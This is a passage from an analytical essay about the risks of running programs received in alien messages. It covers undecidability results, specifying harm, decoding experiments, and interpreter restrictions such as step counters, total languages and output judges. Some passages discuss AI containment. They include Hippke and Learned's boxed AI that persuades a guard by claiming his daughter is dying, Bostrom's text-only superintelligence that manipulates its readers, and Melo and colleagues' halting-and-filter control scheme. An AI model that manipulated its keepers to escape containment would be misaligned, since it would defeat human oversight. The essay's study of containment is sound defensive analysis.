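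Calude and Dumitrescu's choice of weights matters even more. In their main example, they number all programs and give program x a weight of 2⁻ˣ divided by its running time. The factor 2⁻ˣ halves with each program, so a few near the start of the list have nearly all the weight. An N-bit program has a number of at least 2^N, so programs as long as CosmicOS have almost none. They could all run past the cut-off and then stop without noticeably raising the error rate. Calude and Dumitrescu admit that whether a distribution is "natural" is partly subjective, and suggest comparing it with a sample of programs that have stopped, but such a sample can include only programs that stopped during the observation period.

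Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2016), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, count all programs up to a given length equally. They consider programming languages that can describe things about as briefly as any other language. For each such language, any algorithm that tries to decide which programs halt has an error rate that cannot fall below a fixed level above zero, even if the algorithm makes random choices. So whether the error rate can be arbitrarily small depends on how one counts programs.

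Bienvenu and colleagues also worked out how long the recipients would have to wait for nearly all the programs that eventually stop to do so. Suppose the recipients want those still running to make up no more than a share 2⁻ᵏ of all programs of that length. The wait is then about as long as the longest finite run of any program of k bits, with a small correction to k. This is again a busy beaver function, with program size measured in bits instead of states. Halving the share moves the recipients roughly one place further along this function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

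The choice of language matters too. Calude and Stay point out that somebody could design a universal machine on which the single symbol 1 runs a search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. The cut-off depends on the program's length, so it would be very small for this program. They advise choosing an "honest" machine. The sender of an executable message designs the language, so a hostile sender could make a dangerous program look short. The recipients could translate the program into their own language before measuring its length, but even with an honest machine, Calude and Stay think the required run would be hopelessly long for programs of more than about 100 bits.

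None of this gives the recipients a probability for the program they have because, as with Hamkins and Miasnikov's result, it applies to random programs, and a message is not random. A sender who wanted X to happen after 600 years would have written that delay into the program, however rare such delays are among random texts. A friendly sender may also have written a program that never stops, such as McConnell's planetary simulation, which can keep calculating the planets' later positions indefinitely. We would therefore expect a long run without harm from either sender. Such a run is evidence against a hostile sender only to the extent that a hostile sender would have acted by then, and one whose message took centuries to arrive may well be willing to wait.

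### What the recipients learn from a quiet run

A limited run shows the recipients what the program did on those inputs for that many steps. Sometimes that is all they need. Suppose they run McConnell's "unpack" function on one block of data and it stops without performing X. That run is over, and they have its output. If the interpreter always does the same thing given the same program and data, repeating the run would give the same result, so they have no reason to repeat it. But the next block is a new input, and the function might perform X when run on it.

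If the program hasn't stopped, the record covers only the steps it has taken so far. The recipients can safely repeat those steps under identical conditions, but the record doesn't show what any later step would do. The record also may not hold for a different interpreter, if the program can access something that differs between the two interpreters, such as a clock.

The recipients can also draw conclusions about inputs they haven't tried if they run many tests on inputs chosen at random from the same range that people will use later. For instance, if the program would perform X on more than one input in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 tests in a row without X would be less than 5%. This is a good way to find an accidental fault that shows up fairly often, but it is almost useless against `delayed`, which would pass all 3,000 tests if each lasted a day and still perform X in a run that lasted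 585 years.

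## Is harm a property of a program?

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever performs a forbidden action X. People often restate this as a claim about harm. For example, the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which announced the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, reports that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI "would produce harm to the world". This goes beyond the theorem, because a program only turns symbols into other symbols. Whether those symbols cause harm depends on the equipment attached to the computer and on the people who read the output.

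### The instruction that harms humans

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes a built-in instruction, HarmHumans(), that is certain to harm people. This assumption may be reasonable for the machine they have in mind, which acts on the outside world according to its program's output. If the machine controls missiles, for instance, the instruction could be the command to launch them.

The proof also requires T, the Turing machine that runs before this instruction, to be harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues say that it is, because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. They also call "harm humans" a non-trivial property of Turing machines, but if isolation makes T harmless, it makes every Turing machine harmless. The property is then trivial, and a checker that always answers "harmless" is always right. A Turing machine can harm people only if something is attached to it.

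Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes their use of Rice's theorem. Fox defines a trait as any set of Turing machines and points out that the theorem doesn't settle whether a checker exists for a trait that depends on more than the function a machine computes. Fox concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral is not necessarily impossible.

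We can't classify a program as harmful or harmless without first describing the equipment and people around it. A program that switches an output on and off is harmless if the output controls a lamp, but may kill someone if it controls a ventilator. The program's text and the function it computes are the same in both cases.

### An interpreter that only prints text

Suppose that the recipients' interpreter can only do arithmetic, store values in memory and put text on a screen. An alien program running on it can't send data over a network or start a motor. The recipients can tell this from the interpreter's list of operations, without studying the program. As long as the interpreter works as intended, this is true however long or cleverly written the program is.

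The only thing left that could correspond to HarmHumans() is printing something harmful. Displays have occasionally hurt people directly. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) mentions a 1997 Japanese cartoon whose flashing explosion sent 685 children to hospital, though nobody reported lasting damage. A still page of text can harm people only through what they believe, feel or do after reading it.

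The wrapper argument still works if the forbidden step is printing a particular page of text, so no checker can decide, for every program, whether it prints that page. To conclude that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it is harmful, we must also assume that somebody will read the page and that harm will always follow. HarmHumans() causes harm by definition, but a page of text may not, since its readers may not believe it.

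Rice's theorem applies again if we hold the readers and their reactions fixed. Let H be the set of all texts that would harm these particular readers. If H contains at least one text, no checker can decide, for every program, whether it returns a text in H on a given input. This is true even if nobody knows which texts are in H. If nobody will ever see the output, H is empty, and a checker that always returns "harmless" is correct. So whether harm is decidable for the same set of programs depends on who reads their output.

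A program that can send data over a network may do damage while it is running, so the recipients have to predict what it will do. If a program can only produce text, they can withhold its output until it stops, then examine the text before anyone acts on it. They can judge the finished text without having to solve the halting problem.

### A predictable program that kills people

In its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Nobody could have any doubt about what it will do. We can keep the program and change the text:

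```
page:
    print "This compound cures cancer. To make it, follow these steps: ..."
    stop
```

Any sensible checker that looks for forbidden actions would approve this program, because it takes no input, stops after printing one page and contains no instruction that the recipients want to forbid. But suppose the compound described on that page is a slow poison. If people make it and give it to patients, the program will have led to deaths even though it did exactly what the checker predicted.

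Hippke and Learned imagine a similar case, in which an artificial intelligence offers its keepers blueprints for nanobots to cure cancer. They ask whether people should build and release machines they don't understand. They present this as a danger of talking to an intelligent program, but the sender could send the same blueprints as a static document, and the keepers would face much the same decision.

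Conversation lets a program adapt its appeal to the reader. Hippke and Learned's program tells a guard that his daughter is dying and offers the cure in return for something small. A fixed page could do this only if its writer already knew about the guard. Bostrom defines an "artificial intelligence hazard" as one that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from the equipment it initially controls. He thinks a superintelligent program limited to text might persuade people to act for it. The interpreter's list of operations shows what a program can do by itself, so it leaves out anything the program gets its readers to do.

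For comparison, suppose that Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine that nobody has proved will run forever, is modified to print the same page about the cancer cure if it ever stops. The recipients run it on a computer with no screen, printer or network, then erase the memory without reading it. They can't predict whether it would ever print the page, but they can be confident that the page won't mislead anyone.

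| Question | Fixed page, shown to people | Antihydra, output never seen | Do the theorems address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the program do? | Print one known page and stop | Nobody knows whether it will ever print | Yes, for programs in general |
| What does the interpreter let it do? | Put text on a screen | Write to a memory that nobody reads | No, this depends on how the recipients built the interpreter |
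| What will people do with the result? | Perhaps make the compound | Nothing | No |

The recipients write the interpreter themselves, so they can keep it short and easy to check. They have no control over how the alien program is written.

Suppose a program received from an alien civilisation prints a page describing a compound. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not determine from the program alone whether the compound is poisonous. That depends on chemistry and the human body, and the program may contain no information about either.

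Hiding the output avoids this difficulty but makes running the program pointless. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point that completely isolating a superintelligent machine might mean giving up its benefits. Recipients who run a program to learn something will eventually read its output and have to decide what to do about it.

### Proofs need a specification

Programmers verify a program by proving that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof can't make up for anything the specification leaves out. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

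A complete specification is easy to write for sorting but much harder to write for harm. Alfonseca and colleagues end their paper with a story that the mathematician Norbert Wiener used to make this point. A magic monkey's paw grants a man three wishes, and he asks for 200 pounds. His son then dies in an accident at work, and the employer pays the father 200 pounds. The father got what he asked for, but he had not thought to specify that his son must survive.

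Their theorem doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that people can write down, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of strategies for preventing harm. The assumption helps their argument in one way, since it shows that undecidability would remain even if someone had solved the specification problem. But it gives no reason to think that anyone could solve it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves an impossibility result about programs that enter "pre-defined 'harmful' states", and it also leaves others to decide which states are harmful.

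The recipients could write a useful specification for McConnell's "unpack" function, requiring, for example, that it always stop, stay within a set memory limit and return an image of a given size. They might well be able to prove that the function meets this specification, but the proof would not cover what the image shows, which could be the recipe for the poison.

Fox acknowledges that people have to state their wishes precisely before anyone can prove that a machine fulfils them. He quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought that any precise statement is remote from what we normally think. The recipients fear any harm the program might do, but "the program never harms anyone" is too vague to prove. "The program never opens a network connection" is precise enough to prove, but it leaves out most of what they fear.

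### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm could ever be complete. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain we are, on average, whether a case is harmful before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that if harm has its definition outside the specification, then

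I(O;I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains.

Young offers only a sketch of a proof. It assumes that harm, being external, contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, so Young concludes that none exists. But the premise assumes the conclusion. Train departure times, for example, are defined outside a phone, yet the phone can store the complete timetable.

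The computer whose output nobody sees is a counterexample to the inequality. If every possible outcome is harmless, there is no uncertainty about harm, so H(O) is zero and the one-word specification "harmless" is complete. Mutual information is never negative, so it can't be less than H(O).

Young's examples are more persuasive than the theorem. The same chemotherapy may benefit a patient who could recover and harm one who is dying anyway. In an emergency, doctors may have to choose between treating five people with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. Young also imagines a robot that causes psychological harm while following all its rules, and whose defenders say that the rules never mentioned that kind of harm.

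These examples suggest that a complete specification of harm would be extremely difficult to write and that people might never agree on one. But they don't rule out specifying particular harms. For example, a laboratory can forbid network connections without settling what doctors should do in an emergency.

### True information can be dangerous too

The page about the cancer cure was false, but a true one could also be dangerous. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He calls it a data hazard if the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such details, since just learning that a nuclear bomb is possible can help someone who wants to build one. An alien message might therefore be dangerous even if it contained no instructions.

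Bostrom deliberately excludes false information, so his typology doesn't cover a sender who lies about a cure. Garrett recommends the typology as a guide to alien messages, but it also omits one of the dangers that worry him most, a wrong decoding, because that gives people false information. He warns that AI systems trained only on human material may produce fluent translations that are unfaithful to the signal. If one of them mistranslated a recipe for a real medicine, people could make a poison even though the sender was friendly and the program worked perfectly.

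The typology is more helpful in showing how much harm depends on the reader. Bostrom describes a dying woman whose son has been killed in a distant war. A letter telling her would fill her last days with despair, but a stranger could read it without much distress. Harm can also depend on who controls a system. His example is a government database that works exactly as its designers intended. The government that built it may use it only for good, but a later one may use it to find its opponents.

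Almost any useful information is hazardous under a definition this broad. Bostrom includes medical advances that reduce infant mortality, because they might lead to overpopulation, though he stresses that such a risk doesn't make an advance bad overall. If recipients had to rule out every such risk, they couldn't approve a static medical textbook from the aliens either, or publish most human ones. This standard therefore doesn't help them decide whether programs need more caution than pictures or text.

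A certificate would have to name the harms it covers and the interpreter and equipment it assumes. The recipients could certify, for example, that the program `page` will print one page on their interpreter and stop, without sending anything over a network. They would still have to find out whether any compound the page describes is poisonous, perhaps by testing a small amount in a laboratory before giving it to anyone.

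## Can the content be read without running anything?

The simplest way to avoid the danger of an alien program is to read only the message's static content, such as pictures and tables, and leave any code alone. This works only if people can understand the static content and learn something worthwhile from it. With no alien message to try this on, people have tested each other with mock ones.

### Seven pictures

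In April 2016, René Heller, an astronomer at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, posted 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook and asked what they meant. Hippke and Learned later used this test, described in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller 2017), as their example of a safe message.

The first clue is the number of bits, which is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757. Unless the bits are arranged in a single row or column, they fill a rectangle only if its width is 7, 359, 757, 2,513, 5,299 or 271,763. At a width of 359, seven pictures appear one below the other, each 757 rows high.

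A fixed rule then gives the place of every bit. The bits are numbered from 0. Dividing a bit's number by 271,763, the number of pixels on a page, gives the number of complete pages before it and a remainder. Dividing that remainder by 359 gives the number of complete rows before it on its page, and what is left gives the column. Bit 1,000,000, for example, belongs on the fourth page, in row 515 and column 186. A program that follows this rule colours 1,902,341 squares and stops, and no choice of bits could make it run longer or do anything else.

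The first page is a frame that marks the page size. The second counts from 0 to 756 in binary with the ones digit first, so 110 means 1 + 2 = 3, and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers. The fourth shows a wave with two huge numbers above it. The first is the signal's wavelength, 66.3 centimetres, in units of about 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, a length calculated from the speed of light and two other constants of nature. The second is the signal's travel time, 50 years, in units of the time light takes to cross that length. Recipients who have worked out the units can read the numbers on the other pages. The fifth page shows an alien, and the first number on the page, 6.048 × 10³⁴, gives the alien's height as 2.45 metres.

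The first solutions arrived the next day, and Heller had 66 correct ones by early June. About half of the solvers worked independently, and the rest used hints and solutions found online. His results are better evidence that people can work out a message's layout than that they can work out its meaning. He had asked six questions, such as how tall the aliens were, and he acknowledges that these may have steered people towards the right reading of the numbers. He also warns that a real message might have several equally plausible interpretations.

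### A message without pictures

*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) reports a blind test of a message with no pictures. Michael Busch wrote about 75 kilobits in an invented language, and Rachel Reddick tried to read them. Each word is a block of eight digits from 0 to 3. Reddick's copy lacked the first 10–20% of the message and about 2% of the rest, to imitate late detection and gaps in observation. The missing parts did little damage because Busch had repeated the content three times on average.

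Reddick worked mostly with pencil and paper. She noticed that the blocks 00000000 and 00010000 were far more common than any others and occurred almost equally often, and she deduced from their arrangement that they were opening and closing brackets. Between brackets she found lines like these:

```
10000003 01000001 10000003
10031242 01000100 10031243
```

The outer blocks are the same in the first line and different in the second, so the middle blocks mean "equals" and "does not equal". She went on to arithmetic, physical constants, atoms and molecules, and finally a description of the Sun and its planets, including the gases in the Earth's atmosphere. The step from mathematics to physics was the hardest. She needed about twelve hours in all.

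An advantage of this kind of message is that a careful reader could find and fix an error in one line by checking it against another. The decoded text gives the mathematical constant e as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828, but another line gives the square of e correctly.

It helped Reddick that she was a physicist from the same culture as the sender and knew that the message was not a grid of pictures. Five undergraduates also tried the message for up to an hour each. Three found the brackets, and two of these also worked out "equals", "does not equal" and the whole numbers.

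Reddick found one of the Cosmic Call messages trivial by comparison, because she only had to adjust the width of her text editor's window until the pictures appeared. But Busch and Reddick estimate that pictures need about two and a half times as many bits to convey the same information.

### A picture that needed 6,625 steps

The third test was a message that looked like a static picture but was not one. A European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it in May 2023 for *A Sign in Space*, a project by the artist Daniela de Paulis. According to Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?*, the recording was a 4.8-gigabyte string of numbers describing the radio wave, and volunteers extracted from it an 8.2-kilobyte image of five clusters of white dots. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that a community of 5,000 people did this in ten days.

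Understanding the dots took another year. Volunteers suggested that they were a star map, Morse code, molecules or a way of counting from one to five. A decoder who may rearrange an image freely can make it show almost anything. Scientific American explains that people should therefore make only the changes they have found instructions for in the message.

Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli decoded the 2023 signal in June 2024. AccuWeather's *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* reports that they had spent thousands of hours trying ideas and running simulations. The SETI Institute (2024), which published Chaffin's account under a pseudonym, explains that he treated the image as the starting position of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under a fixed rule.

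The rule divides the grid into blocks of two by two pixels. If a block contains exactly one white pixel, that pixel moves anticlockwise to the next corner. All other blocks stay as they are. The boundaries between blocks then shift by one pixel in each direction, and the rule applies again. After 6,625 rounds, the 625 white pixels form diagrams of five amino acids, and in the next round they disappear. In *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, DePaulis adds Chaffin's explanation that the diagrams use groups of one, six, seven and eight pixels for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, after their atomic numbers.

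Chaffin took the rule from instructions at the start of the message. An 8.2-kilobyte image has about 16,400 blocks, so running the rule for 6,625 rounds takes about 109 million checks, which nobody would do by hand. Anyone who refused to carry out the sender's instructions would still have only the dots.

People who have seen the amino acids still disagree about what the message means. Garrett, citing a 2026 paper on the project by de Paulis and colleagues, warns that a genuine message may have more than one coherent interpretation.

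### Is there a line between data and code?

Chaffin's rule can only move pixels around, but that doesn't show it is harmless. A similar rule, which the physicist Norman Margolus published in 1984, can carry out any computation if the grid is large enough, with the starting pattern of pixels as its program. The same file can therefore be viewed as a picture or run as a program.

Some computer security researchers go further and treat every input as a program for whatever reads it, because the input determines what the reader does next. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus promoted this approach, called language-theoretic security, from about 2011. In Heller's message, each 1 makes the viewer colour a square black and each 0 makes it leave a square white. On this view, that is a programming language with two instructions, neither of which can repeat anything or make a choice.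 Problems arise when an input can make its reader do more than the reader's designer intended, as in a buffer overflow.

These researchers recommend formats so simple that a short procedure can check the entire input before any other software uses it. For the simplest formats, which computer scientists call regular languages, the procedure reads the input once and needs the same amount of memory however long the input is. To check Heller's message, the procedure only has to confirm that every symbol is 0 or 1 and that there are 1,902,341 symbols.

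Matching brackets requires a slightly more powerful checker, since no fixed amount of memory can track unlimited nesting. A checker for Busch's language could add one to a counter at each opening bracket and subtract one at each closing bracket. It would reject the message if the count ever fell below zero or did not end at zero.

Both checkers always stop because they take a few steps for each symbol and the text is finite. Rice's theorem does not apply to them because they test only a program's text, not the function it computes.

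But a check of this kind can't separate data from code. CosmicOS, a complete programming language, also consists of properly nested brackets and would pass a similar test. It becomes a running program only when somebody evaluates the expressions inside the brackets. The recipients therefore have to separate data from code in their own software, by deciding which operations it may perform and how many.

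| Message | What the reader does | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Heller's pictures | Colours one square for each bit | 1,902,341 |
| Busch's statements | Looks up each block of eight digits | 14,245 for the full message |
| *A Sign in Space* | Checks each block and turns single pixels | About 109 million for 6,625 rounds |
| CosmicOS, if someone runs it | Carries out functions that the sender defined | No computable limit covers every message of this kind |

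By this standard, the *A Sign in Space* image is closer to Heller's pictures than to CosmicOS, because the recipients can choose the number of rounds in advance and the only operation is to move a pixel.

### Why compressed data looks like noise

A small example shows why compressed data, which a long message would probably contain, looks random. Suppose each letter of a text is chosen independently, with a probability of one half for A, one quarter for B, and one eighth each for C and D.

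| Letter | Plain code | Compressed code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | 0 |
| B | 01 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 110 |
| D | 11 | 111 |

The plain code uses two bits per letter, while the compressed code averages 1.75 because the most common letter has the shortest code. Only about 31% of the bits in the plain version are 1s, which a decoder would soon notice. Half the bits in the compressed version are 1s, and the sequence has the same statistics as a series of coin tosses.

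The same happens with any good compression method. If someone could predict the next bit better than chance, a better method could use that prediction to save more space. Compression therefore removes the patterns that decoders look for, such as the two unusually common blocks that Reddick started from. Garrett points out that very high entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is typical of random processes but also of compressed or encrypted data. Practical methods leave some patterns behind, and error correction adds new ones, but these would seldom be enough to reveal the content.

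The recipients would therefore depend on the enclosed decompression algorithm, and Hippke and Learned conclude that their computer would have to execute alien code. That doesn't follow, because the recipients could study the algorithm until they understood the method, then write their own decompression program.

For the four-letter text, the recipients would need to learn only the table of codes. Their own decoder would read bits until the sequence matched a code, write down the letter and continue. It would stop when the bits ran out, or earlier if the output exceeded a limit the recipients had set. The limit matters because a small compressed file can expand enough to fill a disk. The computer might still carry out billions of steps, but the recipients would have written all the instructions. Programmers have written many JPEG viewers this way, from the published description of the format.

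Recipients could also test whether they had understood the compression method, because a wrong decoder would nearly always produce gibberish. A helpful sender could include one picture in both compressed and uncompressed form, so that recipients could compare their output with the original.

However, the recipients may not be able to work out the method. An advanced sender might use one that no human has thought of and spread it over thousands of definitions. Some formats on Earth already pose a similar difficulty, such as ZPAQ, a compression format from 2009. It stores a decompression program in the archive so that old software can open files that use newer methods. Anyone who wanted to read the files without running these programs would have to understand each new one.

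The most compact form of any data is the shortest program that prints it, and the only decompressor that works for all such programs is a general interpreter. A sender who wanted the best possible compression would therefore send programs. Hippke and Learned's argument holds for such messages, and for any compression method the recipients don't understand, but not for compression in general.

### Results that take a long time to compute

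Some content exists only after a long computation. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this called logical depth. Roughly, the depth of a string of digits is the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. More exactly, for a chosen margin of s bits, it is the shortest running time of any program that prints the string and cannot itself be compressed by s bits or more. The definition includes a margin because a slightly longer program may be much faster.

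A string is deep if it has a short description but every such description takes a long time to carry out. A million 1s have little depth, because a short program can print them quickly. A million coin tosses also have little depth, because no program for them is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence and copies it out, which is quick. One of Bennett's examples of a deep string is a table of the daily positions of the Moon and planets over a century. It contains no more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating each day's positions.

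Bennett proved that no short, fast procedure can turn a shallow string into a much deeper one. The shortest program for a deep string is itself shallow, because it cannot be compressed and so resembles a series of coin tosses. The recipients of such a program therefore have no short, fast way to get its output, and someone has to do the long computation.

The sender could run the program and transmit the result as static content. This usually makes the message longer, as it would if a table of planetary positions replaced McConnell's simulation. But some results that take a lot of computation to find are short and easy to check. If the sender transmitted the prime factors of a 600-digit number, for example, the recipients could confirm them by multiplication.

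*A Sign in Space* could have transmitted the finished picture instead, because the computation here only hid it. Chaffin's rule is reversible, so anyone can draw the amino acids first and then run the rule backwards to scatter the pixels.

Recipients who refuse to run the program can sometimes still reproduce a simulation it contains. If it simulates a planetary system, for example, and they can read the planets' masses and starting positions, they can enter these into their own simulation, because they already know how gravity works. They can't do this for a process whose laws they don't know, unless they learn the laws from the program's text.

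Interactive content is much harder to replace, since no table can hold an answer to every question people might ask. Eurasia Review's *The Next Golden Record Could Talk Back* describes a 2024 proposal by the astronomer Franck Marchis and the researcher Ignacio López-Francos to transmit a language model that another civilisation could rebuild and question. Such a model is mostly a very long list of numbers, and aliens who read the list without running the model would learn almost nothing about the Earth.

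### Reading a program without running it

The recipients can also read a program's code without running it. Malware analysts do this routinely, often with programs designed to be unreadable. One commenter under McConnell's essay made this point in reply to the programmer who had struggled with his colleagues' code. He thought that if an alien program could run at all, people would eventually figure it out.

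The analysis of Stuxnet shows what reading a program can involve. Security companies learned of the virus in June 2010, but analysts at Symantec did not establish until November that it altered the speed of motors. Besides reading the instructions, they had to find out what equipment certain identification numbers in the code referred to, and an outside expert on industrial networks helped them. The recipients of an alien program could not consult anyone who knew the sender's equipment.

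Symantec's analysts at least worked with documented processors. In 2017 Philipp Koppe and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum reported working out part of the undocumented microcode, an internal instruction set, of some older AMD processors. But they did so largely by running test instructions and watching what the processor did, which cautious recipients would want to avoid. A message like CosmicOS would be easier to read because its primer explains the meaning of each instruction.

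All of this code came from humans, and many of the programs were fairly small. Size and style strongly affect how well a program can be understood by reading it. A patient reader could probably understand a decompression function of a few pages, but researchers can inspect every number in a large language model and still can't predict most of its answers without running it.

How much the recipients could read depends largely on what the sender chose to send. Hippke and Learned advise humanity to transmit no code, only things like a plain-text encyclopedia, and images and music in simple formats. If an alien sender had followed the same advice, the recipients could read everything without running a program. They could also read a compressed library if they understood the compression method well enough to write their own decoder. But if the sender had put its knowledge into an artificial librarian,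 they might be able to read only the instructions for starting it.

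## Can restrictions on the interpreter replace analysis of the program?

Recipients who want to learn more from a message than they can by reading it will have to run some of its code. But they write the interpreter, so they decide what a program can do. A rule built into the interpreter applies to every program the sender could have sent, so for several kinds of harm, the recipients don't need to analyse the program.

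### Limits on steps and memory

The simplest restriction is to have the interpreter count the instructions it carries out and end the run when the count reaches a limit, say a trillion. The interpreter also gives the program a fixed amount of memory. Every run then ends, whatever the program, and no run can fill a disk. The halting problem is no obstacle, because nobody has to work out whether the program would have stopped by itself.

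A counter also protects against some programs that would pass any practical test. The program `delayed` counts to 2⁶⁴ − 1, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, before performing the forbidden action X, so a limit of a trillion steps stops it long before then, even if it is run again from the beginning. But if the interpreter keeps the program's memory between runs, the count resumes where it stopped, and the program performs X after about 18 million runs. The recipients therefore have to erase the memory after each run or limit the total number of steps across all runs.

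Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend similar restrictions for AI. They accept that no procedure can decide, for every AI program, whether all its outputs are acceptable, so they propose building systems that always stop. For example, the software that runs a language model can cut off the model's answer after a fixed number of steps. They warn that an agent that keeps calling the model may still run forever, even though each call stops.

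They combine the counter with a filter. A function called the judge takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a stock output that the judge accepts. Everything the system returns therefore satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the model. The judge can check an output only after the model has produced it, so the model must always stop.

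The recipients can't follow the advice to build a safe system from the start, because somebody else built the program. But the counter and the filter are outside the program, so the recipients can put both around any program they receive. A judge for McConnell's "unpack" function, for instance, could check that the output is an image of the expected size. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people care about. They also say that a system that always stops may still be misaligned, and that their paper rephrases established theorems.

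Their other proposal is less useful here. They would give a system the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. They claim that this guarantees the system will eventually halt. It does so only if the system reliably acts to maximise U, and recipients would have to understand an alien program very well to know that. A counter works whether or not the program maximises anything.

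### Languages in which every program stops

A counter may end a run before the program has produced anything. A total language is one in which every program is certain to stop by itself. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, shows how to design one, and his first example is the factorial function:

```
fac 0 = 1
fac (n+1) = (n+1) × fac n
```

To calculate fac 3, the computer multiplies 3 by fac 2, where fac 2 is 2 times fac 1 and fac 1 is 1 times fac 0. Only the first line gives a value for fac 0, which is 1, so the answer is 6. Each call uses a number one smaller than the last, so the calculation must reach 0.

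Turner makes this a rule, known as structural recursion. A function may call itself only on a part of its input, such as the previous whole number, the rest of a list after its first item, or one branch of a tree. Every input is finite, so a function can't keep taking parts of it forever. A compiler can enforce the rule by reading the program's text, and Abel and Altenkirch present a working check of this kind in *A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion*. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a check, because it concerns only the program's text.

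Compare a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture:

```
search n = n,             if n is not the sum of two primes
         = search (n+2),  otherwise
```

The compiler rejects this program because n+2 is not a part of n. It would still reject the program if somebody proved the conjecture false.

The rule also excludes some programs that obviously stop. A fast way to raise x to the power n halves n at each call, but Turner's rule allows only a step from n+1 to n. Turner instead gives the function a list of n's binary digits and removes one digit per call, which is just as fast. He found that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already obey the rule, and conjectured that the rest could be rewritten without becoming slower. He admitted that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor was hard to write naturally. If programmers can calculate an upper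 limit on the number of steps, they can always add an extra input that starts at the limit and falls by one with each call, which amounts to putting the interpreter's counter into the program.

A total language can't express everything. In particular, it can't express its own interpreter. Suppose it could, and call the interpreter run(p, x). It takes the text of any program p that turns a text into a number, along with an input x, and returns the number that p would produce. A programmer could then write:

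```
diag(p) = run(p, p) + 1
```

If `run` is a legitimate program, so is `diag`. Given its own text, `diag` returns run(diag, diag) + 1. But run(diag, diag) is by definition the number that `diag` returns when given its own text, so this number would have to be one greater than itself. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because `diag` would run forever on its own text. In a total language `diag` must return a number, so `run` can't be written in it.

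A sender therefore couldn't get round the restriction by writing a universal machine in the total language and running arbitrary programs on it. The sender could write a version that runs another program for at most n steps, since counting down from n guarantees that it stops. CosmicOS includes a model of a Turing machine, which would need a similar limit before it could be written in a total language.

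According to Turner, his total language can still express every function that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove to be defined for all inputs. One of these is Ackermann's function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. A program that counted up to that number would eventually stop, but no computer could finish running it. Recipients who use a total language therefore still need a counter.

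A guarantee of stopping also leaves other questions undecidable. Take any Turing machine T and write:

```
probe(n):
    run T for n steps
    return 1 if T has stopped, and 0 otherwise
```

This program stops for every n. But whether it returns 1 for some n depends on whether T ever stops, so no procedure can answer that question for every program of this form. Melo and colleagues say that ensuring that a system halts makes its other properties decidable too. That is not true of every program that always stops, but it is true in the case they work out, where inputs have a fixed length of L bits and somebody could in principle try all 2ᴸ of them. It is also true if the interpreter stops every run after the same number of steps and reads the input one symbol at a time, because a program can then read only a limited amount of input.

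Some useful programs are not supposed to stop, such as a planetary simulation that keeps calculating later positions. Turner allows for these by separating finite data from what he calls codata, which may be infinite. A function that produces codata must deliver its next item before it calls itself again. The simulation can then run indefinitely while computing each set of positions in a finite number of steps. Turner also describes an operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses, and a program that answers people's questions would have the same form.

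The main advantage of a total language over a counter is that the recipients can more easily prove things about its programs. In an ordinary language they can't even assume that e − e = 0, because calculating e might never finish. But the sender chooses the language of the message. McConnell's language allows unlimited repetition, so the recipients could use a total language only for the programs they managed to translate into it.

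### Leaving out access to the outside world

A program cannot use an operation that the interpreter's language leaves out, as with the interpreter that only prints text. But interpreters are slow, because the computer carries out several of its own instructions for each one in the program. For a long simulation, the recipients might want to translate the alien program into machine code, which the processor can run directly. The processor has instructions that can write to any address in memory, including those that hold other software, so the language alone no longer protects the recipients.

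Software fault isolation, which dates from 1993, was a solution to this problem. Schneider explains in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a tool edits the program before anyone runs it, adding instructions that check or change the addresses the program uses. Suppose that addresses have eight bits and the program may write only to the sixteen addresses that begin with 1010. Before every write, the tool inserts an instruction that replaces the first four bits of the address with 1010. An attempt to write to 01110011 changes 10100011 instead, which belongs to the program. The program may still ruin its own data, but it can't overwrite anyone else's, and nobody has to predict which addresses it will calculate.

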